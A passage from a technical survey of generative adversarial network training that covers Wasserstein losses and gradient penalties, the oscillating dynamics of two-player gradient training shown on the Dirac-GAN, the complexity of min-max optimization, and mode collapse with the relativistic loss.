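$$\mathbb{E}_{p_g}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[D(x)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[(\|\nabla D(\hat x)\|_2 - 1)^2\big].$$

Each x̂ is a random point on the line between a real image and a generated one, and λ is usually 10. The target slope is exactly 1 because an optimal critic has slope 1 along the lines on which the best plan moves probability. But the algorithm pairs images at random, so it may use different lines. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) points out that the penalty acts only at the sampled points, although the constraint should hold everywhere. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) penalizes only slopes above 1, using max(0, ‖∇D‖ − 1)², and reports that this makes training less sensitive to λ.

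**Spectral normalization**, from *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), works on each layer's weight matrix A:

$$A_{\text{SN}} = \frac{A}{\sigma(A)}, \qquad \sigma(A) = \max_{h \ne 0} \frac{\|Ah\|_2}{\|h\|_2}.$$

σ(A) is the largest factor by which the matrix A can stretch a vector. After the division, no layer stretches distances, and if the activation functions between layers don't either, the whole network is 1-Lipschitz. This limit holds at every input, whereas the gradient penalty only encourages it. But the limit can be stricter than necessary. For example, if one layer multiplies two coordinates by 1 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 1, each layer has σ = 1, but together they shrink every vector tenfold. The bound is also approximate, because software estimates σ(A) by repeated multiplication.

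### Least-squares and hinge losses

The least-squares GAN treats the discriminator as a regression model with target 1 for real data and 0 for generated data:

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[(D(x)-1)^2] + \mathbb{E}_{p_g}[D(x)^2], \qquad L_G = \mathbb{E}_{p_g}[(D(x)-1)^2].$$

If the generator minimizes the least-squares loss (s − 1)², where s is the discriminator's score for a generated image, a score of −3 gives a derivative of −8 with respect to s. This part of the generator's gradient therefore grows in magnitude as the discriminator rejects the image more confidently. With suitable target scores, the least-squares loss corresponds to a Pearson χ² divergence.

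The hinge loss stops rewarding the discriminator once it has separated an example by a fixed margin:

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[\max(0,1-D(x))] + \mathbb{E}_{p_g}[\max(0,1+D(x))], \qquad L_G = -\mathbb{E}_{p_g}[D(x)].$$

Real images that score above 1 and generated images that score below −1 no longer affect the discriminator's update. The generator's loss is the same as in a Wasserstein GAN.

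### Do better losses give better images?

In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven GAN losses on four image sets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 and CelebA (faces). Six of the seven losses used the same architecture. For each loss and data set, they tried 100 random settings of hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, and then retrained the best setting 50 times from different starting weights. They scored the results by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which passes real and generated images through a pretrained network, fits a multidimensional bell curve to each set of features and measures the distance between the two curves, so a lower score is better.

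| Mean FID after tuning | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Least-squares | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| WGAN, clipped | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that most of the losses can reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that none consistently beat the non-saturating GAN. The Wasserstein losses have better mean scores than this conclusion suggests. Clipped WGAN matches the non-saturating loss on MNIST and has a lower (better) mean on the other three datasets. WGAN-GP is far ahead on CelebA but last on MNIST.

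In some cases, tuning mattered more than the choice of loss. The clipped WGAN scored 161.2 on CIFAR-10 with its recommended settings and optimizer, and improved to 55.2 after the search. A loss that is tuned more could therefore beat a better one that is tuned less, so a single best score is weak evidence for a new method. When Lucic and colleagues chose narrower search ranges on Fashion-MNIST and reused them on other datasets, the non-saturating GAN's settings transferred well, while WGAN was more sensitive. The study covers one main architecture and small images, and Lucic and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might show clearer differences between the losses.

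Even a clear win for WGAN-GP would not show that W₁ was responsible, because the method both changes the objective and restricts the critic. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, tested whether the critic measures W₁. They trained a WGAN-GP critic for 300,000 updates on two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, for which they could calculate the distance exactly. The true distance was 41.21, and the critic's estimate, after correction for its slope, was about a tenth of that. Estimating the distance is harder in real training, because the generator keeps changing and the critic typically gets no more than ten updates between generator updates.

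They then trained a generator on faces with a different method, the c-transform, which estimates the distance between batches accurately. The faces came out blurry, while those from WGAN-GP looked realistic.

Part of the problem is that a batch approximates its distribution poorly. Two batches of different real faces are some distance apart even though they come from the same distribution. On CelebA, a batch of copies of the average face was closer to a real batch, on average, than another real batch was. A generator that minimizes the batch distance can therefore lower its loss by producing averages. Larger batches are not a practical solution. Stanczuk and colleagues extrapolated that, even for a simple 20-dimensional bell curve, an error of 0.1 would require more than 10²⁰ samples.

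They also tried a smoothed version of the distance that needs far fewer samples, but the images were still blurry. They attribute the blur to the pixel-by-pixel distance used in W₁, which can be larger between two photographs of the same person under different lighting than between photographs of unrelated things.

These experiments make it hard to credit W₁ itself for the quality of WGAN-GP's images. They don't establish the stronger claim in the title, that the method works *because* its estimate is bad. Several accurate estimators gave poor images, but there may be others that don't. *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports an accurate estimate of W₁ together with competitive images on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using another algorithm based on the c-transform.

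The case for limiting the critic's slope is stronger. A critic that estimates W₁ badly can still slope from generated images towards real ones. In a small test with eight clusters of points, Stanczuk and colleagues found that a 1-Lipschitz discriminator improved both the Wasserstein and the non-saturating GAN, although the JSD gives no reason for the constraint. Lucic and colleagues' results for DRAGAN, which adds a gradient penalty near the real data to a standard GAN loss, are mixed. Its FID was better than the plain non-saturating GAN's on CelebA (42.3 against 55.0) but worse on CIFAR-10 (69.8 against 58.5).

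Arjovsky and colleagues had claimed two practical benefits for their method: stability across architectures, and a loss that falls as the images improve, which would show whether training is working. On photographs of bedrooms, their method still produced recognizable images after they removed batch normalization, a layer that rescales activations, and simplified the generator, while the standard GAN failed to learn. They judged the images by eye and used one set of hyperparameters, so this evidence for stability is only suggestive. When Stanczuk and colleagues trained WGAN-GP on faces, the images improved but the loss did not decrease.

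Wasserstein GANs are also applied to data other than images, where the objection to pixel distances doesn't apply. *Using Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for the Design of Monte Carlo Simulations* (2019) uses them to generate artificial data for testing statistical methods. Whether W₁ suits such data depends on whether the straight-line distance between two records is meaningful. The choice and scaling of the variables can affect this.

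## Why can gradient training of two players fail to converge, and what helps?

A new loss changes what the generator minimizes against a well-trained discriminator, but in practice training updates both networks in small gradient steps. These can circle a saddle point forever or spiral away from it, even when the function is just the product of two numbers.

### The game xy

The function f(x, y) = xy has a single saddle point, at (0, 0). It is linear in each variable, so it counts as convex in x and concave in y, and the guarantees for convex-concave problems apply to it. Its slope in x is y and its slope in y is x. If both players step simultaneously with step size η, the updates are

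$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t.$$

Squaring and adding the two new values gives

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2),$$

because the cross terms cancel. Every step therefore multiplies the distance from the saddle point by √(1 + η²). At η = 0.1 the distance grows by about 0.5% per step, or 1.64 times in 100 steps. A smaller η slows the growth but never stops it.

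The direction of movement, (−y, x), is always perpendicular to the line from the saddle point to the current position. With infinitely small steps, the point would move in a circle around the saddle point. A step of finite length follows the tangent instead, so it ends outside the circle.

Many GAN implementations alternate the updates, changing x first and then using the new x to update y, so y_{t+1} = y_t + ηx_{t+1}. This keeps x² + y² − ηxy constant, so for any η below 2 the point stays on an ellipse and doesn't converge to the solution on this game. Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.1, its distance from the solution stays between 0.98 and 1.03.

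### Looking one step ahead

The extragradient method takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and then applies that gradient from the original position. On xy, with the trial point written as (x̂, ŷ), one step is

$$\hat x = x_t - \eta y_t,\quad \hat y = y_t + \eta x_t; \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta \hat y,\quad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta \hat x.$$

The trial point lies further round the circle, where the direction of movement has turned slightly inwards, so each step now multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴. This factor is below 1 for any η between 0 and 1. At η = 0.1, 100 steps shrink the distance to about 0.61 of its starting value.

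The extra gradient doubles the cost of a step. Optimistic gradient methods avoid this by reusing the previous gradient. If g_t is the gradient in x at step t, the minimizing player's update is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,(2g_t - g_{t-1}),$$

and the maximizing player does the same with a plus sign. The combination 2g_t − g_{t−1} equals g_t plus its latest change, so it is a guess at the next gradient.

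| Method on xy, η = 0.1, starting at (1, 0) | Gradient evaluations per step | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1 | 1.64 |
| Alternating | 1 | between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Extragradient | 2 | 0.61 |
| Optimistic | 1 | 0.61 |

The optimistic method has no previous gradient to use at the first step, so the calculation uses the first gradient in its place. With the same budget of 200 gradient evaluations, it would reach about 0.37.

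Look-ahead converges slowly on this game when steps are small, because its damping comes entirely from the step size. Extragradient halves the distance to the equilibrium in about 139 steps at η = 0.1 but needs about 13,900 at η = 0.01, since smaller steps follow the circle more closely. *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization* (2026) cites a 2020 proof that both look-ahead methods converge at a rate of order 1/k after k steps on smooth convex-concave problems, a class that does not include neural networks.

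### The Dirac-GAN

To see whether GANs really behave like xy, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, built a GAN with two parameters. In their Dirac-GAN, all real data sit at 0 and the generator always outputs θ, as in the earlier example with two point masses. The discriminator has one weight, ψ, and gives an input x the score ψx. Under their sign convention, a higher score means "more likely generated". The generator lowers and the discriminator raises

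$$L(\theta,\psi) = f(\psi\theta) + f(0), \qquad f(t) = -\log(1+e^{-t}).$$

This is the original minimax loss. Replacing f(t) with t would turn it into the game xy.

Suppose training starts at θ = 1 and ψ = 0. The discriminator raises ψ, which gives the generated point a higher score, and the slope moves the generator left towards the data. But ψ keeps growing until θ reaches 0, so the slope is steepest just as the generator reaches the data, and the generator overshoots. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope, and the generator overshoots again in the opposite direction.

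With infinitely small steps, the two parameters change at the rates

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\psi f'(\psi\theta), \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = \theta f'(\psi\theta).$$

Multiplying the left equation by θ and the right one by ψ and adding the results gives zero, so θ² + ψ² never changes. The path is therefore a circle around the equilibrium at (0, 0).

The Jacobian gives the same answer in a form that carries over to larger models. It is the matrix of derivatives of these rates, evaluated at the equilibrium. For the logistic loss f′(0) = ½, so

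$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = \pm \tfrac{i}{2}.$$

Near the equilibrium, a small displacement evolves like e^{λt} for each eigenvalue λ. A negative real part makes the displacement decay, a positive one makes it grow, and an imaginary part makes it rotate. Here the real part is zero, so the displacement only rotates. Each simultaneous step of size h multiplies a small displacement by √(1 + h²/4), so it grows, while alternating steps settled into stable cycles in the experiments of Mescheder and colleagues. Extra discriminator steps per generator step did not damp the rotation. They only change its speed, unless the combined step is so large that training diverges.

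Training fails to converge because nothing flattens the discriminator near the solution. When θ is exactly 0, the generator is perfect, but the discriminator's gradient is 0 for every ψ. A discriminator with a nonzero slope therefore keeps that slope, which pushes the generator away from the data.

Mescheder and colleagues argue that the same problem arises with images. If real images occupy a thin set in pixel space, the discriminator can have a nonzero slope perpendicular to that set without doing worse on real images. Nagarajan and Kolter had proved in 2017 that GAN training converges near the equilibrium when the data have a density spread over the whole space, under some further conditions. The Dirac-GAN shows that the proof needs this assumption. If the data are spread out but very thin in some directions, the real parts of the eigenvalues are negative but tiny. With eigenvalues of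 −0.001 ± 0.5i, for instance, simultaneous steps converge only if the step size is below about 0.008.

The non-saturating loss adds a little damping. Mescheder and colleagues found that it converges on the Dirac-GAN in continuous time, though extremely slowly. A calculation for small displacements shows that the distance to the equilibrium falls roughly as √(8/t), so getting within 0.01 takes about 80,000 units of time. The loss leaves the Jacobian at the equilibrium unchanged, and simultaneous steps of finite size still spiral outwards.

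### Penalizing any slope at all

Two simple gradient penalties provide the damping that the Dirac-GAN lacks. R1 penalizes the discriminator's slope on real data, and R2 penalizes it on generated data:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2.$$

The discriminator subtracts the penalty from the quantity it maximizes. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is ψ everywhere, so both penalties equal γψ²/2. Either one adds −γψ to the rate at which ψ changes, which acts like friction. The Jacobian and its eigenvalues become

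$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & -\gamma \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - \frac14}.$$

Every positive γ gives both eigenvalues a negative real part, so training converges near the equilibrium if the learning rate is small enough.

| γ | Eigenvalues | Behaviour near the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | Circles |
| 0.1 | −0.05 ± 0.497i | Slow inward spiral |
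| 1 | −0.5, twice | Fast approach without rotation |
| 10 | −0.025 and −9.97 | Slow approach without rotation |

The penalty in the last row is too strong. It keeps the discriminator almost flat, so the generator gets little gradient.

The image noise that Arjovsky and Bottou proposed has the same effect on the Dirac-GAN, where Gaussian noise with variance σ² gives the same eigenvalues as a penalty with γ = σ²/2. Noise therefore helps the training dynamics directly, in addition to making a divergence well behaved.

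Mescheder and colleagues extended the result to general GANs with either penalty. Their theorem assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly, that the discriminator can detect any small departure from the data, and that some regularity conditions hold. Simultaneous and alternating training then both converge at a geometric rate from any starting point close enough to the equilibrium. In their image experiments, which included all 1,000 ImageNet classes and faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels, the generated images soon lost variety without a penalty, while R1 kept training stable.

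The theorem does not cover the start of training, when the networks are far from equilibrium. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025), training diverged with R1 alone but was stable with R1 and R2 together. R1 penalizes the discriminator's slope only on real data, so it does little to control the slope on generated images while they are still far from real ones.

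### Why a target slope of 1 can prevent convergence

The WGAN-GP penalty pulls the critic's slope towards 1, whereas R1 and R2 pull it towards 0. This difference matters most at the end of training, because a generator that matches the data stops changing only if the critic is flat. In the Dirac-GAN, the WGAN-GP penalty is larger for a flat critic than for any other slope between −1 and 1, so it drives the critic away from the equilibrium.

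The Wasserstein distance also has a corner at the solution. The best critic's slope changes sign at θ = 0, so it has to jump between −1 and 1 each time the generator crosses the data. A critic with a fixed number of gradient steps per generator update cannot do this reliably. Mescheder and colleagues proved that clipped WGANs generally fail to converge on the Dirac-GAN under these conditions, and reported the same failure for WGAN-GP.

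They also note that a WGAN does converge if the critic trains to its optimum before every generator update. WGAN-GP has produced good images in practice, which their two-parameter model doesn't explain. A generator that fails to converge to a point can still learn to produce images that look fine if it circles close enough to the data.

### Separate learning rates and averaged weights

In 2017, Heusel and colleagues proposed giving the two networks separate learning rates, a method usually called the two time-scale update rule. According to Mescheder and colleagues, the proof that this method converges assumes that the best discriminator varies continuously with the generator. The Dirac-GAN breaks this assumption. Unless θ is 0, the discriminator can always improve by making its slope steeper, so no best discriminator exists. Mescheder and colleagues tried separate rates on the Dirac-GAN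 and saw no improvement.

With learning rates η_G for the generator and η_D for the discriminator, the eigenvalues are ±(i/2)√(η_Gη_D). These are still purely imaginary, so unequal rates alone only stretch the circular path into an ellipse. Unequal rates help more once a penalty adds damping. With an R1 penalty of weight γ, the rotation disappears when η_Dγ² is at least η_G, so a weaker penalty is enough when the discriminator learns faster than the generator.

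Momentum also affects rotation. Ordinary momentum adds part of the last step to the next one, while negative momentum subtracts part of it. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that negative momentum can improve GAN training, but they used no momentum, to avoid having another setting to tune.

Another approach is to average the generator's weights, which does not change the training path. After each step, the software updates a second copy φ of the weights θ by φ ← βφ + (1 − β)θ, with β close to 1, and only this copy generates the final images. When the weights follow a circular path, their average stays much closer to the centre. In the Dirac-GAN, which rotates at ½ radian per unit of time, an average that closes 5% of its gap to θ per unit of time has an orbit about a tenth as wide as that of θ. The average's orbit never shrinks to a point, because the weights themselves keep circling.

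Nowinowski and Krawiec (2026), in *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks*, feed the average back into training. They add a term to the generator's loss that penalizes differences between its images and those of the averaged copy, given the same random input. In the Dirac-GAN this term is (α/2)(θ − φ)². The system now has three variables, and the eigenvalues of its Jacobian solve

$$\lambda^3 + (\eta_G\alpha + \kappa)\lambda^2 + \eta_G\eta_D c^2\lambda + \kappa\,\eta_G\eta_D c^2 = 0,$$

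where κ is the averaging rate 1 − β and c = f′(0). By the Routh-Hurwitz criterion, all three roots have negative real parts if every coefficient is positive and the product of the middle two exceeds the product of the outer two. After cancellation, the condition is simply α > 0. Any amount of self-distillation turns the circle into an inward spiral or a direct approach.

The proof covers continuous time and small displacements from the equilibrium. Convergence can also be slow, because the generator is tied to an average that moves slowly. With both learning rates at 1, c = ½, α = 1 and κ = 0.05, the slowest displacement decays at a rate of only about 0.068.

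Nowinowski and Krawiec found that the gains on images depended on the architecture. The method improved ProjectedGAN's FID on a set of faces from 3.90 to 3.15, and reached the baseline's best score with about a third of the training images. On StyleNAT, a transformer-based GAN, the FID got slightly worse, from 2.17 to 2.27. All these scores come from averaged generators, so ProjectedGAN's gain is on top of ordinary averaging. That gain may not have come from damped rotation, because the new term also uses a pretrained network that compares images.

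### An exactly solvable model with many dimensions

The Dirac-GAN has two parameters and no randomness. *Effective Covariance Dynamics in Solvable High-Dimensional GANs* (Bond and Doğan, 2026) analyses a model with very many parameters and noisy updates, whose average behaviour can still be calculated. Each data point is a mixture of a few hidden features plus noise in n dimensions. A linear generator has to learn the directions of those features, and a discriminator measures how much of a sample lies along a few directions of its own.

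Individual weights move randomly, but Bond and Doğan prove that the overlaps between the real, generator and discriminator directions follow a fixed set of differential equations, with an expected error that shrinks as 1/√n over any fixed period of training. Earlier work on a simpler version of the model found sharply separated regimes in which training recovers the features, oscillates, fails or suffers mode collapse, depending on the learning rates and the noise.

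The 2026 paper allows features to be correlated and to differ between classes. Its equations capture this structure in one matrix, which holds the average product of each pair of feature strengths. When real and generated data have the same matrix and noise level, learning begins once the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds a threshold. Full recovery requires all the relevant eigenvalues to lie between that threshold and an upper limit. The learning rates and noise determine both values. If two features have strength 1 and correlation 0.5, the matrix has eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5. With a threshold of 1.2, training would pick up their shared direction but would miss either feature on its own, since its eigenvalue would be only 1. Correlation that is too strong pushes an eigenvalue over the upper limit and makes the correct solution unstable.

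The analysis describes precisely how the signal, the noise and the two learning rates interact, which local analysis of the Dirac-GAN cannot do. But it depends on a linear generator and a quadratic discriminator, and its thresholds do not transfer to image networks.

### What would count as a solution?

A GAN need not have a saddle point. Suppose half the real data sit at −1 and half at 1, and the generator can output only a single point θ. A Wasserstein critic, whose slope is at most 1, gives higher scores to more realistic inputs. For any θ between −1 and 1, the best critic is D(x) = |x − θ|, which is lowest exactly at θ, so the generator can improve by moving in either direction. If θ is at or beyond either data point, the best critic gives the generator a higher score for moving back towards the other one. No generator and critic therefore form a saddle point, although every θ from −1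 to 1 minimizes the Wasserstein distance.

*GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) shows through theory and experiments that GAN games may lack even a local Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by making a small change alone. The single-point generator has this problem because it cannot match the data. If the generator can match the data exactly and the critic can be constant, those two strategies form an equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing alone.

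As a replacement, Farnia and Ozdaglar propose the proximal equilibrium, which is an equilibrium of a modified game. In this game, the discriminator may improve its choice before the value is computed, with a penalty that grows the farther it moves. A generator that does better only when the discriminator is held fixed therefore loses much of its advantage. They prove that the optimal generator of a Wasserstein GAN provides such an equilibrium.

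Jin and colleagues build the order of play into a local definition. A pair (x\*, y\*) is a local minimax point if y\* is a local maximum of f(x\*, y), and x\* is a local minimum of

$$g_\epsilon(x) = \max_{\|y-y^*\|\le\epsilon} f(x,y)$$

for every sufficiently small ε. The minimizing player must do well against nearby replies, instead of against a fixed y. Every local saddle point qualifies, as *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) explains, but some local minimax points are not saddle points.

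The function f(x, y) = −2x² + 4xy − y², which x minimizes and y maximizes, has a local minimax point at the origin that is not a saddle point. With y fixed at 0, f = −2x², so x can lower f by moving away from 0. But the best reply to x is y = 2x, which raises f to 2x². Whether gradient descent-ascent converges to the origin depends on the learning rates. In continuous time with equal rates, it spirals away. If x learns at less than half the rate of y, it converges, because y replies quickly enough that moving x away from 0 raises f. Separate learning rates can thus determine whether this kind of solution is stable, although they don't make the unpenalized Dirac-GAN converge.

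Local minimax points may not exist either. In the earlier example, (x − y)², neither of the two global minimax points is a local one. Near (0, 1), the minimizing player gains by moving x towards 1, because the maximizing player's best reply, y = −1, is too far away to count as a local move.

### How hard is it to find even a weak solution?

Researchers who study worst-case difficulty use a still weaker target that always exists. Daskalakis and colleagues call a pair an (ε, δ)-local min-max equilibrium if neither player can improve by ε or more by moving at most δ within the constraints. Let G be the largest slope of f and L an upper bound on how fast its gradient changes.

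If δ is below ε/G, every allowed point is a solution, because f cannot change by ε over so short a distance. If δ is close to the width of the whole set, a solution may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard. The local regime lies between these cases, with δ from ε/G up to √(2ε/L). For G = L = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is from 0.01 to about 0.14. A solution always exists in this regime by Brouwer's theorem that a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself has a fixed point. Here the map is a step of gradient descent-ascent followed by projection back into the set.

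Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding a solution in this regime is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have an answer. In its standard example, the task is to find another endpoint in a huge collection of paths, given one path's starting point and a program that lists the neighbours of any node. That path must end somewhere, but following it may take exponentially many steps. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is equally hard, and no one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem.

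Ordinary minimization is much easier. For a function with values between −1 and 1, gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum in a number of steps proportional to L/ε, because each useful step lowers the function, which cannot fall below −1. Gradient descent-ascent has no such measure of progress. On f(x, y) = xy, the value of f rises and falls as the players circle the origin.

A major limitation of the 2020 proof is that it uses coupled constraints, under which the values allowed for x depend on y. GANs and adversarial training have no such coupling, since the generator's weights do not restrict the discriminator's. Bernasconi and colleagues note that the 2020 hardness result holds even when f is concave in y. Known algorithms solve that case in polynomial time when the constraints are separate, so its hardness depends on the coupling. According to *Improved Hardness Results for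 Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024), when the two players have different coupled constraints, the problem is PPAD-hard even for bilinear functions, a family that includes xy.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, removed the need for coupled constraints by proving PPAD-hardness when each variable only has to lie between 0 and 1. Hardness proofs for other games often make one player copy the other, which fails in a zero-sum game: if one player gains by matching, the other gains by moving away. Earlier min-max proofs used coupled constraints to force x and y together. The new proof instead represents each wire of a logic circuit by the gap between paired variables, with a large gap for 1 and a small gap for 0. Any solution of the game either gives the wires consistent values, which solves a PPAD-hard circuit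 problem, or leaves a small gap where there should be a large one, which solves another PPAD-hard problem built into the function.

That result assumes that PPAD problems are hard. The exponential lower bound of Bernasconi and colleagues does not need this assumption, and it holds even for algorithms that can do unlimited computation between evaluations.

Both constructions need many variables. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) considers one variable per player. It shows that any deterministic algorithm needs on the order of 1/√ε evaluations in the worst case to find an approximate fixed point of gradient descent-ascent. For ε = 10⁻⁶, 1/√ε is only 1,000, and a fine enough grid search always succeeds in two dimensions. The bound matters for high precision, because it rules out a method whose number of evaluations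 grows only with the number of correct digits. Kalavasis and colleagues also report that other researchers proved PPAD-hardness in 2026 for quadratic functions of many variables, so the problem can be hard even when the formulas are simple.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni describe the positive results for general nonconvex-nonconcave problems as either local or dependent on extra structure. The R1 and R2 theorem is local because it guarantees convergence only once training is near a good equilibrium. It doesn't show how to get there from random starting weights.

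## Why do generators leave out parts of the data?

Mode collapse occurs when a generator reproduces only part of the variety in the data. A mode is a region where the data cluster, such as the images of one digit. In severe cases, the generator turns almost every noise vector into nearly the same image. In milder cases, which some papers call mode dropping, the images vary but whole kinds are missing. Mode collapse is a separate problem from circling, because training can settle on a generator that produces only images of sevens.

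### One boundary for all samples

Suppose the real data form two clusters, at 0 and 4, and all generated points start at −3. The discriminator can separate the real points from the generated ones with a single boundary between −3 and 0. The generator lowers its loss by moving its points just across this boundary. The discriminator then shifts the boundary towards 0, and the generated points follow until they reach the first cluster, without any step requiring them to move on to the second cluster at 4.

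*Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (Sun, Fang and Schwing, 2020) formalizes this picture as a theorem. The 2014 convexity result treats p_g as the variable, so probability can disappear in one place and reappear in another. A generated sample, however, has to cross the space in between, and the loss may rise on the way.

Their model has n distinct real points and n generated points that can move freely. The discriminator can be any continuous function and is always optimal. With two real points, x₁ and x₂, suppose both generated points sit at x₁. One real and two generated points share that location, so the best discriminator outputs 1/3 there and 1 at x₂. The value function, averaged over the four points, is

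$$\tfrac14\left(\log\tfrac13 + 2\log\tfrac23 + \log 1\right) \approx -0.477.$$

If one generated point moves away, even slightly, the discriminator can single it out and reject it. The value then rises to −0.347, which is worse for the generator. The collapsed arrangement is therefore a strict local minimum, although placing one generated point on each real point would give a lower value, −0.693.

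In general, every arrangement that puts each generated point on a real point, with at least two on the same one, is a bad local minimum. With n real points and n generated points, there are nⁿ − n! such arrangements, which is nearly 10 billion when n is 10. The theorem covers the minimax, hinge and least-squares losses.

### The relativistic pairing loss

*The relativistic discriminator* proposed scoring real and generated images against each other. If D(x) is a real-valued score that is higher for more realistic inputs, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), the two losses are

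$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\log \sigma(D(x) - D(G(z)))\big], \qquad L_G = -\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\log \sigma(D(G(z)) - D(x))\big].$$

The discriminator now estimates the probability that a given real image is more realistic than a given generated one. Scoring above a fixed threshold doesn't help a generated image if the real image it is paired with scores higher.

Sun and colleagues proved that this removes the bad minima in their model. From any arrangement of generated points, there is a continuous path to a perfect match along which the loss never rises. The proof assumes that the function applied to the score difference, here log σ, is concave, has an upper limit of 0 and is negative at 0. The result extends to neural networks that are flexible enough to follow any such path. Sun and colleagues note that training may still not find one.

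The proof also keeps the pairs fixed, with x₁ always matched to y₁ and x₂ to y₂. In practice, training draws new pairs for every batch, which in effect averages over all possible pairs. A direct calculation for the two-point case shows that this difference matters.

| Generated points | Standard loss | Relativistic, fixed pairs | Relativistic, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither on a real point | 0 | 0 | 0 |
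| y₁ at x₁, y₂ elsewhere | −0.347 | −0.347 | −0.173 |
| Both at x₁ | −0.477 | −0.347 | −0.347 |
| One on each | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

With fixed pairs, y₂ can move from x₁ to x₂ without raising the value, but with all pairs, moving away from x₁ raises it from −0.347 to −0.173, so the collapsed arrangement is again a strict local minimum. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to the loss that people use, and support for that loss has to come mostly from experiments.

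Sun and colleagues trained small networks on 100 points in two clusters. The standard GAN got stuck at the predicted collapsed state, where the discriminator output was about 1/3 on the cluster the generator had found and 1 on the other. The relativistic GAN also collapsed but escaped after 800 iterations, about three times faster than the standard GAN. On CIFAR-10, the relativistic loss improved FID from 49.13 to 33.79 with a plain convolutional network, but only from 28.07 to 27.16 when both versions used spectral normalization. On STL-10, another set of small photographs, the plain network did slightly worse with the relativistic loss (an FID of 52.54 against 50.38).

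Pairing doesn't make training stable either. *Bridging GANs and Bayesian Neural Networks via Partial Stochasticity* (2025) reports that relativistic GANs were generally less stable than Wasserstein GANs. On MNIST their mean FID was 101.8 with a standard deviation of 184.3, so some runs must have failed badly. This fits what Huang and colleagues showed for the Dirac-GAN, where the relativistic loss differs from the original only by a constant, so the parameters move in the same circles.

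### What a limited discriminator cannot detect

Sun and colleagues assume a discriminator with unlimited capacity. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) consider one with only p parameters. They define the neural net distance between two distributions as the largest difference in average score that any such discriminator can produce.

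Now take m random samples from the real distribution and let a generator produce only those m images, each equally often. Arora and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the neural net distance between this generator and the full distribution is at most τ if

$$m \ge \frac{c\,p\,\log(Lp/\tau)}{\tau^2},$$

where c is a constant and L limits how fast a discriminator's output changes with its parameters. The theorem assumes that L is finite, that the parameters lie in a bounded set and that the scores are bounded. (A more general version covers other GAN losses if their terms are bounded too.)

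The proof starts with a single discriminator, whose average score over m samples is close to its true average except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in mτ². Discriminators with nearly equal parameters give nearly equal scores, so it is enough to check a finite grid of them. The size of that grid grows exponentially in p, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent, and an m of about p/τ² makes the failure probability small enough to cover the whole grid. No discriminator with p parameters can then tell the m images from the whole distribution. Giving it more real images does not help, because its capacity is the limit.

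For a discriminator with 23 million parameters and a tolerance of 0.1, the number of images in the theorem, p/τ², is 2.3 billion before constants and logarithms. A generator that could produce 2.3 billion different faces would look varied to anyone. The bound shows that a generator can fool the discriminator without learning the distribution. It may explain why generators miss rare details, but not why one would omit common digits. The theorem gives only a sufficient number of images, so far fewer might also fool the discriminator.

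The theorem also does not show that training finds such a generator. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) reports what it calls a crude first test, which varied the discriminator's size and held the other settings fixed. The diversity of the generated images grew almost linearly with the discriminator's size and then levelled off.

### R3GAN: combining pairing with two penalties

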